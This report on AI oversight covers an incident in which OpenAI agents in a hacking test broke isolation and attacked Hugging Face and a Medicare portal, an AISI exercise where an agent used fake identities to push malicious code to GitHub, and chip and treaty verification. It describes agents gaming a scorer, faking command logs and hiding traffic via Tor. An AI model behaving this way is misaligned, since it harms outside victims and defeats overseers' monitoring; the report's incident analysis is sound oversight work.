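OpenAI reports that it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected any of its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running on its models, but saw no link to Hugging Face.

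On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings and linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's investigators had discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. Willison's favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for help with the clean-up.

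No single match would have proved where the attack came from. More than one thief can obtain leaked credentials, and anyone can type the name of an OpenAI server into a script. Hugging Face therefore couldn't tell from the name alone whether OpenAI was the source of the attack, another victim or a decoy. All these matches together were much less likely to be a coincidence, and OpenAI could confirm the link from its records of its agents' actions. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the attack. A week later it added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

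OpenAI might have caught its agents earlier. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and found agents in an ExploitGym run using an internal server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after another alert, staff discovered that somebody had taken over the server and they took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this assessment after it knew what to look for, though it may be right.

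### What the August reports added

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on six days at OpenAI's offices.

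They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face couldn't have counted the agents from its side. Its later technical account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions and still refers to "the agent" in the singular.

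The transcripts also changed the explanation of the motive. Hugging Face believed that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to the test it was taking. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An attacked company can see what an intruder took, but the record of these agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's files.

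Even with those files, the investigators had trouble telling the agents apart. The agents had chosen their own names, such as PHASEONE10841, and the investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project. A later agent with the same task gave itself nearly the same name. To check whether they had the right transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection of about 1,300 transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board.

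This evidence is detailed, but nearly all of it came from OpenAI, the company under investigation. OpenAI set the dates, selected the transcripts by keyword and could remove non-public information from the published text. It also answered questions freely and supplied more data on request, and the investigators say they noted any important removal.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain faked records in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but more skilful ones would be harder to find. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under suspicion. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them in its summaries.

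### The Medicare portal and the invented contributors

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, but the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days after the access. This sequence suggests that OpenAI, not the government, had the evidence linking the agent to its operator.

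The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, was itself the operator and caught its own agents within days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 must therefore have been the model in the other nine runs, about one in five of the 43 in which AISI tested it, although most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

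That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI can't say for certain when the agent understood that the people were real and when it thought they were part of the exercise.

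AISI discovered this on 28 July when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. It notified GitHub before publishing its account, which came out on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

| Incident | Agents' activity | Operator linked it to its agents | Affected organisation told | Days from first activity to notice |
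|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 84 |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 |
| GitHub project | 25–28 July | 28 July | by 4 August | at most 10 |

Hugging Face is the only one of the three known to have detected the intrusion before the operator did, but it did not learn whose agents they were until 20 July. The GitHub maintainer could see the malicious code and several accounts arguing for it, but an investigator needed AISI's transcripts to learn that one agent controlled those accounts. Accounts were also not a reliable way to tell agents apart, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

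Anthropic had developed Mythos 5 but wasn't running the exercise. Even if GitHub had identified the model from its behaviour, it would have known to call Anthropic, but not that a British government institute had to stop the run. The maintainer knew none of this and stopped the attack by judging the code rather than the people who vouched for it.

### An ID for every running agent

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that every running instance of an AI system should have an identifier, much as every Boeing 747 has its own registration. An instance could be one chat session or one agent working on one task. The ID would lead to information about the system, such as its safety certifications and whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues explore a version in which the operator would provide the IDs.

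If every request that reached Hugging Face on 11 July had carried such an ID, the company could have looked up the issuer and asked OpenAI to stop those instances the same day. OpenAI could have searched its records for the IDs and found the transcripts and the test that the agents were taking. If an agent was working for a customer, the issuer could disclose the customer's name only to an investigator with a good reason to ask. An ID would also let the affected organisation begin the search. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did not notice until August what its agent had done in June. An ID in the portal's records could have led the Australians to OpenAI as soon as one of them became suspicious.

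An ID helps only if the operator attaches it and the agent can't act without it. OpenAI meant its ExploitGym agents to have no contact with the outside world, so it had little reason to give them an ID for outsiders to read. The agents reached Hugging Face partly through an OpenAI server and other companies' services. These intermediaries sent their own requests, which probably would not have carried an ID attached to the original. Agents that faked records of their own commands to get a better score might also have altered an ID stored on a machine they controlled.

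The operator could instead have a gateway outside the agent's machine add the ID to all outgoing traffic, and block every other route out. But OpenAI already had controls that were supposed to block those routes, and the agents got past them. If an operator's controls don't contain its agents, it can't rely on those controls to label the agents' traffic.

AISI was in a better position to use IDs because it had deliberately let its agents download tools from the internet. A gateway could have allowed labelled downloads and blocked Tor. AISI now plans tighter network controls for these exercises, which would provide much of the same protection whether or not the traffic carries an ID.

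A website could also refuse visitors without an agent ID, but people and ordinary programs don't have one, so a missing ID, like a missing signature under Web Bot Auth, proves little. To keep out an agent that pretends to be several programmers, GitHub would have to ask every contributor to prove they are a distinct person. Many volunteers who prefer pseudonyms would object, and a patient attacker could still recruit or pay a real person.

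### Logs, registered addresses and a duty to notify

Developers' logs provided most of what is known about the attack on Hugging Face, including which models were involved, how many agents took part and why they did it. An ID could not replace these logs, because it would only identify which log to open. But logs are useful only if somebody searches them and the agents can't rewrite them. Investigators may also be unable to get them. If the intruder had been an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computers, as Hugging Face considered possible, the model's developer would have had no record of the attack, and the criminal would have been unlikely to share one.

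Operators could also register the network addresses that their agents use, so that a site could look up where an unknown visitor came from. An address is harder to forge than a name in a script, because an agent can't easily fake it on a connection that needs replies. But an agent can send its traffic through somebody else's machine. Some of the activity against Hugging Face passed through a third party's application on a rented cloud machine, and AISI's agent used Tor. A lookup would have led to whoever ran the last machine in the chain, and Hugging Face would then have needed that party's records to trace the activity further. Registration would work best for agents that stray by accident and make no effort to hide.

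A legal duty to notify would shorten a different part of the delay. EU data protection law normally gives companies 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it to a regulator. If operators had the same time to tell an organisation affected by an intrusion, Australia would have heard about the Medicare access between 4 August and 3 September, since OpenAI became aware of it in August. That is 47 to 77 days after the event instead of 84. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew, and a deadline that starts with awareness can't shorten that part. It may even discourage operators from looking for intrusions, unless the law also requires monitoring.

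The same duty wouldn't have made OpenAI call Hugging Face sooner, because OpenAI called on the day it found the link. A duty that covered smaller incidents might have. On 26 May, during research that OpenAI considers unrelated, its agents used six exposed Hugging Face access keys and created a repository on the site. Around the same time, an internal team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission. If OpenAI had then been required to find out where its agents had gone and tell the owners, Hugging Face could have had a warning and a contact at OpenAI more than six weeks before the attack.

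## Checking AI chips and data centres across national borders

The United States doesn't let Chinese companies buy its most advanced AI chips without a licence, but smugglers have got round the rule. A government that restricts exports of AI chips usually knows who bought them, but it also needs to find out where they are now. An international agreement to limit AI development would be harder to verify, because each state would also need to know what the other's chips were computing.

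### Measuring distance with a clock

Smuggling often starts with a legal export. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips, and somebody relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The original export papers may be accurate, so officials need evidence from the chips themselves.

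Suppose an American company exports a GPU to a data centre in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. The verifier runs a "landmark server" in Singapore, at a known address. The server sends the GPU a nonce and starts a clock. The GPU signs the nonce with the private key that its maker certified, as it would in an ordinary attestation, and sends back the signature. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time limits how far away the GPU can be:

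distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond through a vacuum and about 200 km through optical fibre. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the signal had at most 2 milliseconds in each direction, so the GPU is within 400 km by fibre. A cautious verifier would allow 600 km, the vacuum limit, because a radio link can be faster than fibre. Either limit rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, since a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds even at the vacuum speed.

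The GPU's owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a GPU can seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, as long as its key stays inside it. A computer in Johor can't make a GPU in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor, because forwarding the nonce and waiting for the signature would take too long. But if someone has extracted the key, as Chuang and colleagues did with physical access to servers, a cheap computer in Johor could sign the nonces while the GPU ran in China.

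A slow reply proves very little about where a GPU is, because the network may be busy, the cable may take a roundabout route, and every millisecond the GPU spends on the signature adds 100 km to the fibre limit. Landmarks also have to be close enough to the GPU to show which side of a border it is on. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 4-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi wouldn't show that a GPU was still in Vietnam.

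Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the timing part of the method on rented GPUs, without using keys inside the chips. Their first attempt, on a machine said to be in Sofia, gave a distance limit of 3,168 km at best, which ruled out New York and Tokyo but not Reykjavik. They then had 169 devices in RIPE Atlas, a worldwide measurement network, time their connections to a rented B200. They discarded one device that reported an impossibly fast reply from far away. The nearest of the others measured 0.79 milliseconds, which put the GPU within 79 km of it. Together, the measurements placed the B200 within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named. They could place an older V100 only to within 270 km, because it had no landmark so near.

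If a chip has no protected key, a dishonest provider could let another computer answer in its place. Alpay and Alpay suggest identifying each GPU by a map of the tiny delays between its processing units and its memory. One GPU's map hardly changed over six hours of heavy use, and a simple classifier always distinguished that GPU from one of a different model, though two GPUs of the same model should be harder to tell apart. A host could also record a map and try to send a copy, so a protected key is better evidence where the chip has one.

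Location checks look cheap compared with most other methods in this field. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey by Ansari (2026), cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

GPUs that don't respond at all are a harder problem. Suppose a company has exported 10,000 GPUs, and in an average month 2% of them are broken, in storage or switched off for repairs. If smugglers take another 50 to China, officials see about 250 unresponsive GPUs instead of about 200 and can't tell which 50 were smuggled. Somebody has to visit the sites or demand an explanation for each unresponsive GPU.

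### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a group including Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster introduced a version in the House. The US House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip. A House committee approved a rewritten bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

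*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the annual defence bill, is a looser version. It gives the department a year and lets it accept several kinds of "chip security mechanism": a timed check from a landmark server, a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site, or a periodic statement that all the chips are accounted for. The statement must come from an American company or another organisation the department considers reliable. A company that makes one must show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips.

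A timed check can run every hour and needs only the cooperation of the chip's host. An auditor can find a GPU that is switched off, but the owner could move it the day after the visit. A company's own statement is only as reliable as the company's controls and honesty, although lying to the department would put the company at legal risk. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes timed checks as the hardest option to evade. It adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, also found them the cheapest.

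The amendment also lets the department require a report if a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. The department may keep a record of each chip's location and user. However, the requirement applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a GPU already in a foreign data centre seems to fall outside it until it moves. The department could also waive the rules if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

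The Act is close to becoming law as part of a defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's defence bill included the Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* quoted unnamed sources who said that the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed had approved including the Act in the final bill on 3 December. They expected the text within days and said the Act had changed little. Congress still had to pass the bill, and its terms may differ from Huizenga's amendment. If the bill keeps his one-year deadline and becomes law in December 2026, the rules will be due in December 2027.

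### Nvidia's objections and its tracking software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026. According to Infobae, it called the requirements new, unproven and possibly unworkable. Trade associations have also demanded that the technology first be "validated at a global deployment scale", according to the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act. The Center objects that nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. Still, a few tests on rented GPUs can't show how often checks would fail on millions of chips behind company firewalls. Introducing the checks gradually would provide that evidence, and Huizenga's amendment lets the department set different requirements for different regions.

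The claim that location checks may be technically impossible is weaker. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop", and prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Foster is promoting the bill, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment on his account.

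Nvidia also argues that smugglers divert very few chips. In October, it said that the amount authorities and reporters had found was tiny compared with China's existing capacity. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, has linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That figure covers the purchases whether or not any of the hardware was smuggled, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had counted every one of Megaspeed's GPUs. But Nvidia had sold those GPUs, which gives it a reason to conclude that a large customer is honest.

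Nvidia already has software that could help with such counts. NVIDIA (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as an open-source program that customers install on their servers to send data on each GPU's health and configuration to Nvidia's cloud. Tom's Hardware reports that the software can also estimate a GPU's location, partly from network delays. It was optional when Nvidia introduced it in December 2025. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, since a smuggler would decline to use it.

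Nvidia then made the software compulsory for some customers. It first required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that gives them preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026, it extended the requirement to some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States, three days before Huang appeared at a Senate hearing on how Nvidia's chips had reached China. These providers must use the software to show what chips they have and where, for audits by the Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that the company will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

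The new rule should make it harder for an enrolled provider to buy 10,000 GPUs and quietly resell 2,000. It does less to stop a shell company that never installs the software. How much the location data proves also depends on details Nvidia hasn't given. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has not said when the requirement starts or how audits will check location. The software offers cryptographic attestation on the two latest generations of GPU, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper, where the reports come from a computer the customer controls.

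A correct location doesn't show who is using the GPU, either. A Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia over the internet without importing anything. The Commerce Department addressed this with separate rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Enforcing them requires checking who the cloud provider's customers are, which a landmark server can't do.

### China's concern about hidden controls

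Chinese officials have asked what else a chip that can report its location might do. In the summer of 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia representatives over American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China. Lee, Amin and Lun report in *U.S. explores location trackers for AI chips, official says* that Nvidia replied that its chips contain no "backdoors".

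Much of the machinery for checking a chip's location could also be used to switch the chip off. If a GPU regularly contacts an approved server, its maker could program it to stop working when it gets no approval. Ansari describes proposals to do this, called "region locking". Huizenga's amendment states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or a physical change to the hardware, but a later law could still require any of these. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips need a licence to operate and must verify it before they connect.

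Nvidia can't easily prove that its chips have no hidden controls. Outsiders can read the code of Fleet Intelligence, but this doesn't show them what the firmware or the circuits underneath do. Like the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a buyer could test a chip for years without sending the one message that triggers a secret function. The United States would face the same difficulty if it had to rely on Chinese chips to report their own activity accurately.

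### What an agreement between states would have to check

The United States has an advantage in checking exported chips because American companies design them and certify their keys. In an agreement between two states, each side owns its chips, guards the buildings that house them, and may make some of the chips itself. Its engineers can work on them for years without supervision. Researchers have proposed several layers of checks for an agreement between two such states to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Ansari assesses most of these checks.

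Each state would first declare its data centres and let inspectors count the chips. A registry would record every advanced chip from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium. This is easier because there are few factories to track. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could make chips with features below 14 nanometres. Satellites could look for undeclared data centres, which give off a lot of heat.

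Electricity meters would then show roughly how much computing a site could be doing. If each GPU uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a site drawing 100 megawatts could be running about 71,000 of them. But inspectors couldn't tell AI training from a climate simulation from the meter alone, and they could easily miss a small run. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 150 kilowatts on average, which would be 0.15% of the site's power. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

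Inspectors could learn more from network traffic and how busy the processors are. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But if only 1% of a site's jobs are AI training, most of the jobs it flags will probably be something else. More importantly, the 95% comes from settings where nobody was trying to fool the software. A state hiding a training run could make its power use and traffic look like a simulation's, and Ansari reports that no one has systematically tested the software against such disguises. Accuracy also falls when a training run is spread over several cloud providers.

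Attestation could give inspectors direct evidence about the computing job, such as a signed statement that the total computation had stayed below the limit. In April 2026, Ansari considered this out of reach for large training runs because protected computing on Nvidia's GPUs didn't yet work across several GPUs at once. Asad and Grunseid have since trained on eight protected B200s, but the largest runs use thousands of GPUs. A state also has unlimited physical access to its own machines, and attestation is weakest against someone with that access.

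### Re-running a sample of the work

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, has proposed a way to check training that relies less on the chips' own reports. During a training run, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights and sends a hash of it to a server that the inspectors trust. The developer keeps the snapshots and records the data and settings used between them. Later, the inspectors pick some of the stretches between snapshots at random, repeat the recorded training from the snapshot at the start of each, and check that they arrive at the snapshot at the end.

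The developer must hand over the hashes before it learns which stretches the inspectors will pick, so it can't alter only those records. The re-run happens on a computer cluster that both sides trust, because neither wants the other's inspectors to leave with its weights. Since GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run, the inspectors must also accept small differences in the results, and a cheating developer would try to keep any discrepancies within that allowance.

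Suppose 1% of the logged stretches are false, perhaps because the chips were training a banned model. The sampling formula used earlier for substituted answers gives 300 random checks a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding at least one false stretch. If the log contains 100,000 equal stretches, those checks repeat only 0.3% of the computation. If only 0.1% of the stretches were false, the same 300 checks would have a 74% chance of missing them all, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one.

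Checks on declared chips, however many, cannot detect undeclared ones. If a state keeps 5% of its chips in a hidden building, every part of the official log can still be accurate. The scheme therefore depends on the registry, the satellites and any other source, such as a whistleblower, that could reveal the building.

### Ansari's 20 mechanisms

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring (seven), verification (six) and enforcement (seven), and rates how ready each one is. Some get two ratings because a simple version is ready but a more secure one isn't.

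| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | a production system or working prototype exists | cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | needs engineering but no basic research | software location checks, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | plausible, but no working prototype | on-chip metering, proof of training, hardware off-switches |
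| Speculative | an idea with no clear route to a product | joint approval of training runs by several governments |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties most need, especially on-chip metering, proof of training and enforcement built into the hardware, are the least ready. On-chip metering would count the calculations a chip performs, so that nobody could exceed the agreed limit unnoticed. The H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and software can access them. One proposal would instead spread 10,000 small security circuits of about 40,000 transistors each across the chip. Together they would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion, so space on the chip isn't the obstacle.

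Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Work that began when the paper appeared would finish between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, so the few companies that dominate the industry today may no longer be able to put the new circuits into nearly all advanced chips.

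The ratings come from published papers, not trials, and even a high rating can overstate how ready a mechanism is. Ansari rates site inspections as currently deployable because inspectors can already visit a data centre and count its chips. But the paper also cites Brundage and colleagues, who judged that the strictest kind of AI audit, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, was not yet feasible.

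Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans, are more optimistic about a stricter treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in training and verify the cap by tracking chips and checking their use. They believe this would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will is missing.

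MIRI and Ansari disagree less about the tools than this suggests. Barnett and colleagues, also at MIRI, rate inspections of data centres as highly ready and on-chip mechanisms as far from ready, and Ansari relies on their ratings. The difference is partly in what inspectors must confirm under the treaty. Inspectors can see that a chip is switched off or that a factory has stopped making chips, but they would need tools that don't exist yet to confirm that a working chip is doing only permitted training. A broad halt is therefore easier to verify than a detailed set of rules, though states are probably much less likely to agree to it.

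*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) argues that states' ability to reach an agreement may depend on their ability to verify it. It assesses verification methods on the assumption that states may try to cheat. By that standard, the 95% accuracy of workload classification provides little assurance.

### Confirming a property without revealing a design

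Nuclear inspectors have already faced the problem of checking something its owner won't let them see. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on ways to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a nuclear weapon. Inspectors can confirm this by measuring the radiation, but the full measurements could reveal how the weapon works.

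Their solution was an information barrier. A computer inside a shielded box compares the measurements with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The box shows only a green or red light. The host could rig the box, and the inspector could build in a way to record the measurements. They can reduce both risks by keeping the electronics simple enough for each side to examine, and by building several identical boxes so that the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and another to take apart. The three parties developed the equipment but never put it into routine use on weapons.

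A protected chip that reports only "below the limit" would do much the same for AI, and the neutral cluster in Shavit's proposal serves a similar purpose. But a GPU is far more complicated than a radiation detector, so a hostile state would have many more places to hide a change. Plutonium can also be identified by its radiation, while a GPU gives off the same heat whether it is training a banned model or forecasting the weather. The plutonium in a container stays the same after an inspection, but a GPU can switch to a different job within seconds, so AI inspectors would need continuous records where nuclear inspectors can often rely on a seal.

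### Evidence of tampering

No chip maker can guarantee that a state with a well-equipped laboratory will never break into a chip. Ansari argues that a treaty doesn't need that guarantee. IAEA inspectors use seals and cameras to detect interference in time for other governments to respond, and AI hardware could meet the same standard by making tampering visible.

To gain much from tampering, a state would have to alter many chips, which gives inspectors many chances to find one. Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips and altered 10,000 of them to under-report their work. If inspectors examine chips at random and recognise an altered one only half the time, each examination has a 5% chance of exposing the fraud, and 60 examinations have about a 95% chance. Each chip also has its own key, so stealing one key doesn't let the state forge reports for the other 9,999 altered chips.

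This argument assumes that inspectors can choose the chips, open them and take some away, which a state may refuse. Inspectors also need to be able to tell tampering from accidental damage. If one seal in 200 breaks by accident, they will find hundreds of broken seals in a country that has not tampered with any chips. Some designs would make tampering obvious by permanently disabling a chip when they detected an intrusion, but a false alarm would destroy expensive hardware, and a rival might find a way to trigger one.

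### The sceptics' case

Even if inspectors could monitor large training runs perfectly and confirm that every run stayed below a computation limit, AI systems might keep improving. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a hidden site would need only an eighth as many chips after three years. Developers can also build on an existing model with further training, train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or let a finished model spend longer on each problem. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who treat these methods as loopholes in rules based on training computation.

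Hidden sites may also become easier to use together. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers in different continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but if the method works for much larger ones, a state could spread a banned training run across many buildings that each look unremarkable in satellite images.

The political objection is that if one country's companies could disable another's chips, few governments would rely on those chips for hospitals or weapons. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would spread that power, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Inspectors might also be spies, or at least learn where a rival's most valuable data centres are.

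Supporters can answer some of these objections by setting more modest goals for verification. A limit that negotiators revise every year could keep up with better methods for a while, and monitoring may be worthwhile even if it only makes cheating slower and more expensive. More modest goals don't solve the problem of undeclared chips, because many of the advanced GPUs now in use left the factory before anyone kept a registry. States would have to start by estimating how many the other side already owns, and smuggling makes that estimate less certain.

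The United States and China are at a much earlier stage. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI after a summit between their presidents. The American announcement also included a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel lets one government warn the other about an incident, but it doesn't give either the right to count chips or enter a data centre.

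## Legal powers to inspect AI systems

Any government can set legal conditions for companies that sell AI in its territory, though neither the United States nor China can send inspectors into the other's data centres. The usefulness of these conditions depends on who inspects, what access they get, how they know that the system they examine is the one customers use, and what happens when that system changes.

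### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and most agents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Recent amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date.

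The Office normally starts by requesting documents. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies, the Office may test the model itself. It may also do this to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The European Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Its *Article 92* page gives the legal text on these powers.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, gives the details. Inspectors may get access to the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to alter the system's state during a conversation. They may get everything the provider's own employees can use, and more. But the access has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a provider could argue that a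 narrow question doesn't justify opening up the weights.

The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging of what the inspectors do. This keeps the test questions secret, but those logs might have shown which version of the model answered.

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires a provider to prove that the model it gives inspectors is the one its customers use. The provider gets some warning, because the request for access includes its purpose and a deadline, and the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" beforehand. A dishonest provider could use that time to prepare a better-behaved version. Inspectors with access to the hosting machines could hash the weights that are serving customers, but only if the Commission asked for this. In September, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern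 mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

Under these two texts, a model update doesn't trigger a new evaluation. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the model's risks change significantly or if the Commission based its decision on misleading information, but someone must first notice the change or the misleading information.

A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

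The Commission began by asking companies for documents. The first requests date from 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and others covered copyright and training data.

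It isn't entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as legally binding, but their title was "Simple request for information". For certain other AI systems, companies may ignore a "simple" request and can be fined only for a false answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* interprets the rules for general-purpose models as also allowing fines for providers that don't respond.

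A shortage of staff may limit the AI Office more than a lack of legal powers. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

### Illinois and California

An Illinois law passed as SB 315 will require each large developer of the most advanced AI models to retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. AI auditors are still developing such standards, which accountants have had for decades.

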